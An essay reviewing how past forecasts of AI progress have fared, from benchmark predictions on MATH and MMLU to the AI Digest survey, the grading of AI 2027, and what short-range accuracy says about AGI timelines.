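In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, paid forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict AI's scores on four benchmarks over the next four years. On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, the best system at the time scored 7%. The forecasters expected about 13% by June 2022 and 52% by June 2025, but a Google model scored 50.3% in June 2022. Steinhardt had found the 2025 forecast startling, and wasn't sure that even the top of his own range would have reached 50%.

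| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 13% | 50% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exam) | 57% | 68% |
| Recognising actions in short videos | 73% | 75% |
| Classifying images altered to fool the system | 70% | 67% |

The first two results were far out in the tails of the forecasts, partly because of how the forecasting platform, Hypermind, worked. In a comment on *AI forecasting one year in*, a participant explained that the platform limited how wide a forecast could be. He thought there was a 40% chance that the MMLU result would have been inside his 90% interval without this limit. The MATH result would very likely have been above his 95th percentile anyway.

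Steinhardt then made his own forecasts for June 2023, and *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) compared them with four other sets. The Metaculus community did best, slightly ahead of Steinhardt. AI experts came third, followed by superforecasters, who had probably expected too little progress. The original Hypermind forecasters came last, but they had answered before Google's result, while the others had mostly answered after it. Forecasters with an extra year of news should do better, so Hypermind's last place is weak evidence about its forecasters' skill.

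### Experts and superforecasters

The experts and superforecasters in that comparison came from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants forecast threats to humanity and tried to persuade one another. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores the forecasts on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and finds that the two groups were about equally accurate overall.

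But those questions also covered subjects such as bioweapons, nuclear weapons and renewable energy. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the experts did better on AI. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters | Likelihood ratio for the experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
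| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. For forecasts of this result, the experts' log score is −2.5 and the superforecasters' is −3.8. Both scores are poor, and the two groups' Brier scores (0.84 and 0.95) differ only slightly.

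Multiplying the four ratios gives 65 to 1 in favour of the experts, but this would be right only if the questions were independent. All four depend on how fast language models improved, so together they probably provide about as much evidence as one or two independent questions, somewhere between 2 and 13 to 1. That is still a reason to prefer the experts on the next AI benchmark.

A better record on short-range AI questions is a much weaker reason to prefer a group's forecasts of extinction risk, the tournament's main subject. According to Longterm Wiki, the median expert gave AI a 3% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave it 0.38%. Someone could badly underestimate AI scores on the MATH benchmark and still be right that very capable AI won't kill everyone, because extinction also depends on what people and governments do with such systems.

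### What 421 people expected of 2025

AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, runs a yearly survey in which anyone can forecast the next twelve months. According to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025), 421 people answered the first survey between November 30, 2024 and January 20, 2025. Most heard of it through the site's newsletter or its posts on X, and half of the respondents expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, so the group was far from typical, even compared with AI researchers.

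Epoch AI reports the results. The last column shows the percentage of respondents' 80% intervals that contained the answer, so a well-calibrated group should be near 80%.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result | Intervals containing the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research problems; 1 is the human experts' standard) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 55% | 88% | 81% | 87% |
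| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard maths) | 2% | 40% | 41% | 77% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

The intervals contained the answer 81% of the time for the benchmarks and 65% of the time for the other two questions. The combined figure for all seven questions, about 77%, looks like almost perfect calibration but averages over this difference. The respondents' 906 intervals were also scored against only seven results, so this is closer to seven tests of calibration than to 906.

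The accuracy of the FrontierMath forecast was also partly luck. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, raising the best reported score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was about 30% too low among people who answered before the announcement and about 10% too high among those who answered after it. These errors offset each other, so the combined median was within a percentage point of the result.

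The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of a rise for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. These median forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50% each time would have scored. A fourth question, on persuasion, never resolved, because OpenAI dropped the category.

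A forecast for 2026 shows how a question can become hard to settle within a year. On January 14, Ajeya Cotra predicted what METR's 50% time horizon would be at the end of the year. This is the length of software task, in human working time, that the best AI completes half the time. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 and a 20% chance of more than about 40. The best model at the time managed about five. Within weeks, a new model reached about 12 hours, as Cotra recounts in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). From there, doubling every six months would give more than 40 hours by the end of December, and doubling every four months would give about 80.

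Cotra judged her forecast much too conservative. She is probably right, but the evidence was weaker than it sounds, because METR's 95% interval for the new model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which includes her whole range. In November METR published a version of the test with longer and more open-ended tasks, in a paper whose title describes AI's abilities as "harder to measure" (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Anyone scoring her forecast will have to decide which version of the test to use.

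### Grading a scenario by its speed

*AI 2027* makes dated predictions, mostly without probabilities, so in February 2026 its authors graded it by estimating how fast reality was moving compared with the story. A result of 100% means reality has kept up, and 50% means it has moved half as fast. For example, the scenario has the leading company reach a $500 billion valuation in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI reached that figure in October, after six months, which on the simplest calculation is a third of the predicted pace.

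AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that, across the quantitative predictions, progress was roughly 65% as fast as the scenario forecast. If that pace continued, the rise from automated coding to superintelligence, which the scenario places in 2027, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The group expected computing power and the research workforce to grow more slowly later on, and its own model then gave a range of mid-2028 to mid-2030.

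The result depends heavily on how the predictions are averaged, which the scenario did not specify. The 65% comes from averaging within categories first. If every prediction counts equally, the mean is 75% and the median 84%. The group prefers the lower figure because seven of the fifteen predictions are about computing power, and it cares more about what AI can do. That is reasonable, but a critic could also defend equal weighting.

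The choice of starting point matters just as much. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 104% of the pace of a central trajectory from AI Futures Project's 2025 model, but at only 66% of the pace of the curve originally published with the scenario, which contained an error. The forecast of how much AI speeds up AI research scored badly for a different reason. In a reply to a reader, AI Futures Project explained that it had set the early-2025 value too high, before METR's trial found that AI tools slowed experienced programmers down. By late 2025 the true value had risen to about the group's original estimate for the start of the year. The speed-up may therefore have grown at a good rate all year, even though measuring from that estimate shows almost no growth.

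In August 2026 the estimate rose to 70–90%. Part of the rise may come from the grading, because AI Futures Project removed old predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025. On one of those benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified, the scenario expected a rise from 72% to 85%, but the best score was 74.5%. Removing expired predictions makes sense for measuring how fast AI is moving now, but the misses should stay in the record for judging the forecasters.

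In November, Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI was already speeding up AI progress by as much as the scenario had predicted for five months later. In August, a similar indicator had been among the furthest behind the scenario. Some of the change came from new measurements at Anthropic, so a reader can't tell how much of it was real acceleration over those three months and how much was earlier speed-up that the group hadn't been able to see.

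A percentage of predicted pace is easy to understand, and it gives the authors a quick way to correct their dates. Unlike a proper score, though, it doesn't reflect how confident they were, and it can't handle events that may never happen. In the scenario, for instance, China's government merges the country's AI projects by mid-2026. The authors think they would probably have heard of this by now, but a percentage of predicted pace can't express that miss.

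The measure also doesn't compare *AI 2027* with a rival forecast. Suppose a sceptic had predicted the same events at half the speed. If actual progress is 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, it is 130% of the sceptic's pace, so the sceptic is off by a factor of 1.3 and *AI 2027* by a factor of 1.5. At 75%, the sceptic is off by a factor of 1.5 and *AI 2027* by 1.3. The two forecasts would be equally accurate at about 71%. The February grade therefore favours the sceptic, and most of the August range favours *AI 2027*, though neither publication makes this comparison.

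The group also judged most of the scenario's qualitative predictions to be on pace, while admitting that some had already been true at publication. A commenter on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* objected that nobody can grade claims about whether a model is "aligned" until something goes wrong. Another reader thought the group had graded itself generously on the prediction that companies would update their models "frequently", since the scenario never gave a number.

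### Ninety per cent of the code

Company heads often give a date and a number but leave out what the number refers to. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told the Council on Foreign Relations that he thought AI would be writing "90 percent of the code" within three to six months, and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve months.

The first deadline was September 2025. If "the code" means all the code that programmers produce, the prediction clearly failed. In October Amodei said that it had come true within Anthropic and at some of the companies it worked with. That claim is narrower than his March prediction, which was about the world and didn't mention Anthropic's own code. In the sentence about twelve months, he said only that something "may" happen, so no outcome could have contradicted it.

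Amodei predicted the share of code that AI would write, though critics have sometimes read him as predicting that AI would do 90% of programmers' work. AI can write most of the lines in a program while people decide what to build and find out why it fails. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives an idea of this gap with an October 2026 estimate that the company's agents succeeded on their own at only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run its models for users. Such figures measure finished tasks, not the share of code that AI wrote, so they can't settle Amodei's prediction.

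Other forecasts were clearer. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that in 2025 one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. None did, according to *2025 in AI predictions*, so this forecast has a Brier score of 0.36. Elon Musk said that AI would "probably" be smarter than any single human by 2025, which the same review marks as mostly false.

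The State of AI Report grades its own predictions every year. Of the 69 it made between 2018 and 2025, it counts 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses. This openness is unusual, but as with Kurzweil's predictions, the 48% hit rate means little without stated probabilities.

### Which way the errors run

Many people think that forecasters underestimate how well AI will do on tests and overestimate how much it will change the world. Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who says that models become more impressive at the rate people with short timelines expect, but more useful at the rate people with long timelines expect.

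Some forecasts underestimated AI's technical progress and overestimated its social effects. AI reached the forecast results on MATH, MMLU and the olympiad early, and public concern about technology in 2025 rose far less than respondents expected. Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario had AI beating people at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025. Astral Codex Ten notes that this happened in 2022, and that the wave of AI propaganda he predicted did not appear.

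But there are counterexamples on both sides. Forecasters twice expected too much of AI on SWE-bench Verified, and in 2022 they expected too much of it on images altered to fool AI. McLau expected far too much of AI in mathematics, where others had expected far too little.

Revenue is the clearest exception among real-world effects. The survey's median forecast was about half the true figure, even though Epoch AI thinks the respondents were more optimistic about near-term AI than almost anyone else. Cotra, who ranked third among the 421 respondents, predicted only about $17 billion. The survey's outdated starting value partly explains the low forecasts. The companies' revenue was actually about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024, but even tripling that would have given only $19 billion.

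Two reports from November 2026 reached opposite conclusions. Naam argues that AI does much worse on real research inside OpenAI than forecasts based on benchmarks imply. METR's study of Anthropic found that most people had underestimated AI's effect on real research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that scores for the company's models had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, and that METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. thezvi recalls that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

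The two findings are compatible. METR's 1.9 is the growth rate of an index of benchmark scores, so if benchmarks overstate AI's abilities, they may overstate the acceleration too. And an agent that fails at most long tasks can still save a researcher a lot of time. In OpenAI's figures, the success rate on tasks that take a person four to eight hours was low but grew fast, from 13% in March to 35% in October.

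A better dividing line may be whether a computer can check the work. Developers can train AI by trial and error on code and mathematics because a program can check the answers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that gains on such tasks remain exponential, but that METR's staff found no AI-designed evaluation useful. That distinction would explain why progress on MATH came earlier than forecast, but not why forecasters were too optimistic about SWE-bench, where a program also checks every answer. So the record doesn't support a simple correction, such as moving every benchmark forecast earlier and every social one later.

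### From next year's scores to the date of AGI

People follow short-range AI forecasts mainly in the hope of learning whom to trust about AGI. The AI Futures Project openly uses near-term results to revise its longer-range forecasts when it compares the pace of events with its scenario and moves its dates to match. This works only if forecasters with different timelines expect different things in the near term.

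In the AI Digest survey, respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than the rest, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Accuracy scores ran from about −6 to 2, and averaged −0.014 for the first group and 0.059 for the second, a difference small enough that it could easily be chance (p = 0.39). This is a rough test, but a year of results on five benchmarks gave readers almost no reason to move towards either group's view.

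Two models can also agree closely for a year and then diverge widely. For example, both might start with a time horizon of 12 hours and a doubling time of four months. The doubling time stays constant in the first model, while in the second each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

| Time from the start | Constant doubling time | Shrinking doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 96 hours | 125 hours |
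| Two years | 770 hours | 5,000 hours |
| Three years | 6,100 hours | 45 million hours |
| 40 months | 12,300 hours | Infinite |

The second model reaches infinity after 40 months because each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, and 4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + … months adds up to 40. After one year the two models differ by only 30%, while METR's interval for a single AI model in early 2026 spanned a factor of twelve, so nobody could tell from the first year's data which was right. After three years they differ by a factor of about 7,400, and a forecaster's date for AGI depends almost entirely on which one she chose.

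The starting point hardly matters in the second model either. A horizon of 12 seconds would also become infinite after 40 months. The blogger titotal made this objection in 2025 to the model behind *AI 2027*, which gave such curves a large weight. A good match with recent data is therefore weak support for such a model's date, because the date depends mostly on the curve's shape, which recent data barely test. The AI Futures Project accepts part of this objection. In August it called the disagreement about the curve's shape a weakness of forecasts based on time horizons, and added two methods that depend less on that shape.

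Forecasts based on the same new evidence can still give different dates. In November Lifland and colleagues applied several forecasting methods to METR's findings about Anthropic. Their full model, limited to runs that matched a 1.7-times speed-up, gave a median of February 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher. A simpler version gave July or September, and extending the trend in employees' reported productivity gave mid-2028. thezvi read the same report and put the chance of such a system in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, though he agreed that timelines should be shorter.

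To separate two views, a scorer needs questions on which they disagree. Suppose a forecaster with a short timeline gives a 95% chance that AI will pass some benchmark next year, and a sceptic gives 90%. If it passes, she leads by less than 1.1 to 1. The two might disagree more about whether METR's staff will find an AI-designed evaluation useful by the end of 2027. If she says 70% and he says 20%, a yes puts her ahead by 3.5 to 1, and a no puts him ahead by 2.7 to 1. The Forecasting Research Institute has looked for such questions about AI risk by asking people how each possible answer would change their long-range forecasts. This also shows whether a question bears on those forecasts. If the sceptic says that a yes would not change his date for AGI, a yes can count against his METR forecast but not against his timeline.

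Some sceptics have made predictions that conflict with short timelines. *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025) predicts that by the end of 2027 AI will still not be "meaningfully self-improving". Lifland's group expects close to the opposite. The word "meaningfully" is vague enough that people could already dispute whether it applies. METR found that AI was causing most of the acceleration at Anthropic, but that human researchers remained in control of the work.

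Evidence on whether short-range skill lasts over decades is rare, because someone has to keep the forecasts that long. Philip Tetlock and three colleagues published a study of such forecasts in 2023. In 1988 and 1997, experts had estimated the chances that countries would acquire nuclear weapons, or that national borders would change, within 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists were more accurate than generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Accuracy also fell faster as forecasts looked further ahead on subjects where specialists had shown no advantage at short range.

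This gives some support to judging long-range forecasters by their short-range results, if the subject stays the same. But Tetlock's team deliberately chose things that change slowly. A country without nuclear weapons in 1988 would probably still have none in 2013, and a specialist's knowledge of its politics stayed useful for much of that time. By contrast, an AI forecaster who predicted 2025 benchmark results well learned about systems that companies replaced within months.
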